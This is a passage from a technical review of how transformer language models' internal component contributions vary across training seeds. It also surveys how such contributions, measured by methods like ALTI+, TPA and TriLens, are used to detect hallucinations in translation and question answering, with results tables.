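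The smooth curve also appeared when BLOOM processed random tokens, so it does not depend on meaningful text. Training data does seem to matter, because the position terms were jagged in a small transformer trained only on addition problems. The ten lowest frequencies explained about half of their pattern, compared with over 99 per cent in GPT-2.

In these results, models from different organisations share a recognisable structure, which counts against a strong reading of the claim that geometry is model-specific. But Song and Zhong examined only one pretrained copy of each well-known model, so we can't tell from their main comparisons how much the structure varies between seeds. The results also show that a term can have a similar shape in different models but differ widely in size.

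### Similar vectors, different contributions

Two models can have similar hidden vectors that are sums of very different terms, and comparing only the hidden vectors would miss this difference. Suppose both models have the hidden vector $(1, 1)$ for some token. In the first, it is the sum of an attention term $(1, 0)$ and a feed-forward term $(0, 1)$, and each term's norm is 0.71 times that of the hidden vector. In the second, the attention term is $(3, 1)$ and the feed-forward term is $(-2, 0)$. Their norms are 2.24 and 1.41 times that of the hidden vector, and the feed-forward term points away from it.

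Most studies of seeds compare the hidden vectors, often by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' hidden vectors for the same tokens, with each model's average vector subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the dot products between tokens in one model are proportional to those in the other. Rotating all of one model's vectors therefore leaves CKA unchanged.

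Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared the hidden vectors and attention heads of language models trained repeatedly from different random seeds. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-like model, most with 50 seeds and the largest with five. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of each other run, then averaged these similarities. In one eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. The heads that varied most between runs tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones.

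The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues suggest this helps explain why retrained models behave similarly despite their different attention patterns. Their comparison is indirect, however, because they measured the heads by the cosine of their attention weights and the residual stream by CKA, and equal scores need not mean equal similarity. How much a head contributes also depends on more than its attention weights.

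They also found that replacing Adam with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking the weights slightly at every update, made the heads of deeper models much more consistent, with almost no change in performance. Mickus and Vázquez don't list weight decay among the training settings for their translation models. Their models trained from different seeds may therefore differ more than they would with weight decay, although nobody has tested this for translation.

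### Can a rotation explain the differences?

The directions of a hidden vector's axes are partly arbitrary, so two runs might learn the same geometry in rotated coordinates. Norm ratios and cosines would not be affected by this. If a rotation $R$ acts on a term $z$ and on the hidden vector $e$, then

$$\frac{\|Rz\|}{\|Re\|} = \frac{\|z\|}{\|e\|}\qquad \frac{(Rz)\cdot(Re)}{\|Rz\|\,\|Re\|} = \frac{z\cdot e}{\|z\|\,\|e\|}$$

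A rotation alone therefore can't account for the differences that Mickus and Vázquez found between seeds.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, argues that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between the hidden vectors of retrained language models. McCann studied nine versions of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, trained with different random seeds. For one version, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild hidden vectors from a small number of features. The autoencoder rebuilt another version's vectors less accurately than always predicting their average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two sets of vectors, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance.

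Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the effects of components carry over less well from one training run to another. McCann trained a tiny transformer on bracket sequences five times with different seeds, keeping the input and output matrices the same. After aligning the other runs with the first, McCann used the effects of components in the first run to predict their effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold McCann had set in advance.

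This fits the idea that retraining preserves the sums better than the terms. But neither experiment measures norm ratios or cosines of the terms, and a network with about 100,000 parameters may not be representative.

### How much does high similarity tell us?

A high CKA between two seeds doesn't show that their shared data and settings made them similar. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared language models that weren't derived from one another, and every pair scored above 0.5, the threshold below which an earlier method treats models as unrelated. Randomly initialised versions of the same models mostly scored much lower, so training itself makes even unrelated models more alike. To show that shared data and settings matter, one has to compare seeds with models trained differently, as Mickus and Vázquez did.

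CKA can also understate similarity. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), trained models scored only 0.013 to 0.015 at middle layers, while untrained ones scored 0.81 to 0.82. The paper attributes the low scores to a few very large entries in the trained models' vectors, which dominate the calculation. Such entries also strongly influence norm ratios and cosines, so two seeds could differ on these indicators mainly because of them.

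Other studies find that large-scale patterns persist across seeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed the CKA between every two layers of the same model, compared the resulting patterns across three seeds, and found correlations above 0.99. But this shows only that the layers relate to one another in the same way in each run. The models also started from transformer blocks pretrained on formal derivations, so the three runs may have shared much of their starting point.

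*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of a small language model are strikingly similar in overall structure but differ in detail. The researchers examined only one seed closely and don't know what causes the differences.

### Do the seeds behave alike?

Differences in geometry are less surprising if the models also make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. The seeds' predictions first became more alike, as all the models learned how common each token is. Between about 256 and 2,000 updates, the predictions grew apart, although every model was still improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.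 Predictions were most similar for common words and function words, and less similar for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Models trained on the same data can therefore behave differently, even when they improve steadily. Mickus and Vázquez don't report how much their three Russian models' translations differ, so some of the variation in geometry could reflect differences in the translations themselves rather than different ways of arriving at the same translation.

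van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, emphasise stability. They trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, which made ten runs per size with the original ones. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. At each size, probes for properties such as parts of speech and named entities improved in much the same way across seeds. But van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for every run, so this shows that the same information was available, and leaves open whether it was in the same directions or came from the same components. On multiple-choice questions, the answers of different seeds agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

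Two of the fifty runs were clear outliers, both among the ten models with 410 million parameters. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy suddenly dropped, long after statistics of their weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs. Three models picked at random from those ten would include at least one outlier 53 per cent of the time. Mickus and Vázquez had only three Russian models, so we can't tell whether s1, the one that stands apart in the input split, is a rare exception or reflects normal variation between runs.

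## Can contributions identify individual faulty outputs?

Mickus and Vázquez found that changes in their indicators correlate only weakly with changes in the quality of individual translations, which suggests that contributions reveal little about any one output. Hallucination detection is a test of this. A hallucination is fluent output that the source doesn't support, such as a translation that praises the hotel staff when the original describes the view from a window.

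A low correlation doesn't rule out a good detector, because hallucinations are rare. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a model's translations are hallucinations, and that an indicator ranks them all below the other translations, as the quality scores do. Suppose also that within each of the two groups the indicator is unrelated to quality. Its Spearman correlation with quality is then

$$3f(1-f)$$

which is 0.03 if one translation in a hundred is a hallucination. The indicator would catch every hallucination, yet its correlation with quality would be lower than most of those that Mickus and Vázquez found.

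### How much of a translation comes from the source

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, extended ALTI to encoder-decoder models. In each decoder layer, the output of the cross-attention block is a normalised sum of several vectors from the encoder and one from the residual connection. Their method, ALTI+, scores each vector by its Manhattan distance from this output. It then divides the residual vector's score among the words of the translation so far, using their scores in the self-attention block. Each layer thus has a source share and a translation share, which add up to one.

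From the second layer on, the translation's positions already contain source information, so ALTI+ combines contributions across layers as rollout does. Suppose every position has a source share of 0.4 after the first layer, and in the second layer 0.3 of the contribution comes from the encoder and 0.7 from the translation's positions. The total source contribution is then $0.3 + 0.7\times0.4 = 0.58$.

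ALTI+ leaves out the decoder's feed-forward layers and, like ALTI, reduces vectors to percentages at every layer. It also stops before the output matrix, so the scores don't depend on which word the model predicts.

As a first check, Ferrando and colleagues used the cross-attention scores in the fifth of six layers to align German and English words. The error rate was 38.8 per cent, compared with 47.7 for attention weights and 41.4 for vector lengths. They averaged over five training seeds, and the standard deviation was 1.3 points, so the scores seem to work about equally well in each retrained model, at least for word alignment.

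They then induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the translation so far, and found that the source contribution fell. This was encouraging, but a model may behave differently when it hallucinates without an inserted token.

### Natural hallucinations in one translation model

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on hallucinations that a model had produced spontaneously. They used 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had selected from 1.8 million as likely to be faulty. Annotators had judged 323 to be hallucinations and 1,044 to contain less serious errors. Dale and colleagues averaged the source contribution over all output tokens in each translation and treated a low average as a sign of possible hallucination.

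The table gives two measures, both in per cent. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than one randomly chosen from the other translations, so random guessing would score 50. Precision is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90 per cent of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision | AUC, fully detached | Precision |
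|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Log-probability of the translation | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |

The last four detectors are external models. LaBSE and LASER compare sentence vectors of the source and the translation, XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other, and COMET-QE is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation.

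ALTI+ matches the best external models at detecting translations with no connection to the source, and has twice the precision of log-probability. For hallucinations in general, its precision is 12.5 per cent, barely better than the 9.5 per cent from flagging translations at random. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging causes this. If a model hallucinates three words out of ten, the other seven keep the average up.

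They also used the scores to repair translations. For 200 source sentences, the model generated several alternative translations and a detector picked one. Choosing the alternative with the highest source contribution cut the hallucination rate to well under half, about as much as choosing by COMET-QE did. The proportion of correct translations rose from 20 to 49 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for LaBSE. But for sentences that the model had already translated correctly, choosing by source contribution slightly lowered the average COMET score, from 0.27 to 0.25. Source contribution is therefore good for detecting translations that are detached from their source, but of little use for telling an adequate translation from a better one. This is consistent with the weak correlations that Mickus and Vázquez found.

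### Eighteen translation directions

The 2022 results came from one model and one language pair. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, collected translations in 18 directions from NLLB, a multilingual model, and had professional translators mark hallucinations and omissions. Each direction has between 144 and 197 sentence pairs. The score is the proportion of pairs of translations with different severity labels that a detector puts in the right order, averaged over directions:

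| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unusual attention patterns | 0.53 | 0.61 |

ALTI+ detects natural hallucinations less well than the model's own log-probability does. It performs best only on hallucinations that the researchers induced by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. This shrinks the vectors whose contribution ALTI+ measures, so its success there is hardly surprising.

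Two examples show why a single threshold is difficult to set. NLLB correctly translated ":::Jeez." into Spanish as "Dios mío", with a source contribution of 0.58. It translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo" with the same source contribution, but the annotators marked "amigo" as a hallucination.

ALTI+ was more useful for individual words, where it beat log-probability at finding invented ones. The calculation can also be reversed to measure how much each source word contributed to the translation. A low average suggests that the model left something out. This measure was the best detector of omissions, with a score of 0.77.

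External methods depend on how well their training covered the language. XNLI fell close to chance for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, while the internal methods declined less. But BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model trained to predict similarity of meaning in many languages, was the best or joint best detector of hallucinations overall. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) later obtained competitive results on the same data without using the translation model's internals. It aligns the words of the source and the translation and counts those left unaligned, which also separates hallucinations from omissions.

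### The pattern of contributions

A low source contribution may not be typical of hallucinations. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) triggered hallucinations in an English–Chinese model by misspelling or capitalising source words, or by inserting a token into the source. They measured contributions by relevance propagation, using a rule that keeps only positive contributions. The source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations.

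The conflict with ALTI+ could come from the attribution rule or the type of corruption. Ferrando and colleagues corrupted the partial translation, while Xu and colleagues corrupted the source.

Two other patterns did distinguish the hallucinations. Most of the contribution came from a few source words, often at the beginning of the sentence, and the distribution of contributions hardly changed from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the largest contributions shift through the source as the model translates the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this shift by the cosine between the source contributions at neighbouring stretches of output, which stays near 1 if the distribution doesn't change.

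They fed these measurements to a small neural network with fewer than 400 parameters. None of its nine inputs measures how much comes from the source as a whole. They trained one network for each language pair on about 1,000 artificial examples, then tested it on natural translations, of which 189 out of 423 (German–English) and 111 out of 408 (English–Chinese) were hallucinations. The figures are AUC in per cent:

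| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of contributions | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same inputs computed from attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| XLM-R classifier | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Probability of the translation | 37.7 | 49.8 |

Without the inputs that measure movement, the AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0. Without those for individual source positions, it hardly changed.

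The model's own probability was among the best detectors in *HalOmi* but no better than chance here. The ranking of detectors evidently depends a lot on the model and on how the researchers chose the test sentences. Hallucinations are also much rarer in ordinary text than in these test sets. When Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 10,000 news sentences, only 45 per cent of its twenty most confident warnings were correct. Requiring a warning from LASER as well raised the precision to 89 per cent but left only nine warnings.

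These results apply to dedicated translation models. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a survey by Guerreiro and colleagues which found that large language models hallucinate differently when they translate. They tend to write in the wrong language, add material or fail to translate at all.

### TPA: splitting a token's probability

Lu and colleagues designed TPA for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Here a hallucination is an answer that contradicts or goes beyond the documents. The method starts with the probability of each token in the answer. Let $\Phi(h)$ be the probability that the token would have if the output matrix and softmax acted directly on a hidden vector $h$. Write $h_0$ for the input embedding, $h_l$ for the vector after layer $l$, and $h_l'$ for the vector between that layer's attention and its feed-forward layer. The probability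 $P$ that the model really assigns is then

$$P = \Phi(h_0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\big[\Phi(h_l')-\Phi(h_{l-1})\big]+\big[\Phi(h_l)-\Phi(h_l')\big]\Big) + \big[P-\Phi(h_L)\big]$$

The terms come from the embedding, attention, the feed-forward layers and the final normalisation. As in IG-Lens, the intermediate values cancel. $\Phi$ skips the final normalisation, so the last term contains everything normalisation changes.

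Suppose that a one-layer model has $\Phi(h_0)=0$, $\Phi(h_1')=0.2$, $\Phi(h_1)=0.5$ and $P=0.8$. Attention gets 0.2, and the feed-forward layer and the normalisation get 0.3 each.

TPA next divides the attention term among the heads using a softmax over their vocabulary projections. If one head adds 2 to the token's score and another adds 0, they get 0.176 and 0.024. Finally, it splits each head's credit among the question, the documents, the earlier words of the answer, and the current token, in proportion to the head's attention weight on each. If the first head places three quarters of its weight on the documents and the rest on the question, the documents get 0.132 and the question 0.044.

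Only the total does not depend on convention. The softmax shares a weakness with *DePass*, because a head that lowered the token's score still gets positive credit if attention as a whole raised the probability. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that attention weights can be large where a head copies almost nothing. Hidden vectors also mix information from the first layer on, so credit for "documents" is credit for attending to the documents' positions, which by then also hold information from the question if it came earlier in the prompt.

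The result is seven numbers per token. Lu and colleagues average each number separately over the nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in an answer, 18 in all, because heavy use of the feed-forward layers may be normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. They then train XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the resulting 126 averages from answers labelled as faithful or hallucinated.

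The main dataset is RAGTruth. For Qwen3-8B, which it doesn't cover, the researchers generated new answers and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. On 450 answers from another model, Claude's labels agreed with human ones 82 per cent of the time. These are the AUC scores for TPA and three of its rivals:

| Model | TPA | NoVo | TSV | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.787 | 0.761 | 0.661 | 0.704 |
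| Llama 2 13B | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.812 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.821 | 0.826 | 0.777 | 0.709 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.797 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.771 | not tested |

NoVo uses the lengths of selected attention heads' outputs. SAPLMA trains a classifier on hidden vectors, and TSV first shifts the hidden vectors so that true and false answers separate more easily. TPA beats both hidden-vector methods on every model where the paper compares them, and beats NoVo on four of five. TPA's result for Llama 3 may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the classifier's settings on the same answers they later used for cross-validation.

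They also tested three of the models on Dolly, which has only 100 examples. The paper's AUC column for Dolly contains negative values, which are impossible for an AUC. TPA had the highest F1 for two of the three models.

In the ablations on RAGTruth, ignoring parts of speech and using only the seven averages lowered F1 by 1.8 to 4.6 points. Leaving out the final normalisation lowered performance by 5.8 per cent in Llama 3, so a term that most analysts treat as a nuisance was informative. The ablations did not include a classifier that gets only the total probability for each part of speech. Since the seven numbers add up to that probability, such a test would show how much splitting it into seven contributes.

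TPA is also slow. Extracting the numbers took about 20 seconds per answer on the researchers' hardware.

### TriLens: uncertainty in each term

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, measure how undecided each part of the network looks. At every layer they take the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running sum, and apply the final normalisation, the output matrix and the softmax to each. This gives three probability distributions over the vocabulary. From each they keep only the entropy

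$$H = -\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If only two tokens have any probability, the entropy is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when one has 90 per cent. A model with $L$ layers yields $3L$ numbers, which go to a small neural network.

TriLens uses the terms of a component split but doesn't add them up, since the sum of their entropies has no useful meaning. The normalisation also gives every term a standard size, which removes its original length. The method's success is therefore evidence that the separate terms are worth examining, but not that their norm ratios are.

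Yang and colleagues tested three models on four question-answering datasets, with 10,000 examples from each and equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers. TriLens had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations, between 0.81 and 0.94. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810.

The models read finished answers rather than writing them during the test, and one of the datasets, HaluEval, includes prewritten wrong answers. High entropy may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between the model and text it didn't write, which could be easier to detect than a mistake the model makes itself.

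### Do the terms beat raw hidden vectors?

The TriLens ablations help to answer this. Here are the AUC scores averaged over the 12 combinations:

| Input to the classifier | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden vectors (SAPLMA) | 0.767 |
| Entropy of the running sum | 0.868 |
| Running sum and feed-forward output | 0.893 |
| Running sum and attention output | 0.897 |
| All three entropies | 0.909 |

TriLens leads SAPLMA by 14 points, but 10 of those come from the entropy of the running sum, which requires no decomposition. Separating attention from the feed-forward layers adds the other 4, and adding either term helped in all 12 combinations. Giving a linear classifier three copies of the running sum's entropy changed almost nothing, so the improvement isn't merely due to having more inputs.

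The entropy of the running sum is a function of the hidden vector, so it can't contain information that the vector lacks. Its advantage must be that a classifier with 8,000 training examples doesn't have to learn to compute it from thousands of numbers. SAPLMA also uses only selected layers, while TriLens uses all of them. By contrast, the separate attention and feed-forward outputs do contain extra information, because the hidden vectors at the ends of two neighbouring layers reveal only the sum of the outputs added between them. A fairer comparison would give one classifier the hidden vectors of every layer and another the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer, but neither paper includes it.

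### One classifier for each model

Detectors can work well even if Mickus and Vázquez are right that geometry is specific to the model. Suppose that in model A the final normalisation contributes 0.3 to the numbers in hallucinated answers and 0.1 to those in correct ones, and that in model B these values are reversed. A classifier fitted to either model makes no mistakes on that model. But A's classifier mislabels every answer from B, and if we pool the two models, the contribution doesn't distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones.

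With TPA, a large contribution of the final normalisation to numerals indicated hallucination in Llama 2 7B but a correct answer in Llama 2 13B. The most informative measurement in Llama 3 was the documents' contribution to prepositions, while in Llama 2 and Mistral it was their contribution to nouns. Lu and colleagues conclude that the signs of hallucination differ between models, and that a detector therefore has to learn them.

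TriLens shows similar differences between models. On HaluEval, the running sum's entropy best separated right from wrong answers at layer 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5, layer 10 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 1 of 42 in Gemma 2, counting from zero. The best layer also varied between datasets within one model, so not all of the difference comes from the models.

Both papers train a new classifier for each model, and neither tests a classifier on a different model, so we don't know whether the classifiers transfer between models. Yang and colleagues did test transfer between datasets. TriLens had an average AUC of 0.848 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, compared with 0.907 when trained and tested on the same dataset. SAPLMA's AUC across datasets was only 0.678. So the entropies reflect something more general than the quirks of one dataset.

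ALTI+, which needs no training, provides the closest thing to a test across models. Treating a low ALTI+ source contribution as a sign of hallucination worked in Guerreiro and colleagues' German–English model and, less well, in NLLB. The detector based on unusual attention patterns performed strongly in the German–English model but was close to chance in NLLB. The languages, texts and annotation guidelines also differed, so we can't attribute these changes in performance to the model alone.

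A TriLens classifier trained on one of these models can't be used directly on another, because it takes 84 inputs for Qwen2.5, 96 for Llama 3 and 126 for Gemma 2. Models that differ only in their seed would give the same number of inputs. One could, for example, fit a detector to one of the three Russian models of Mickus and Vázquez and apply it to the other two. If it stayed accurate, the differences in geometry between seeds would matter less for detection than they seem to.
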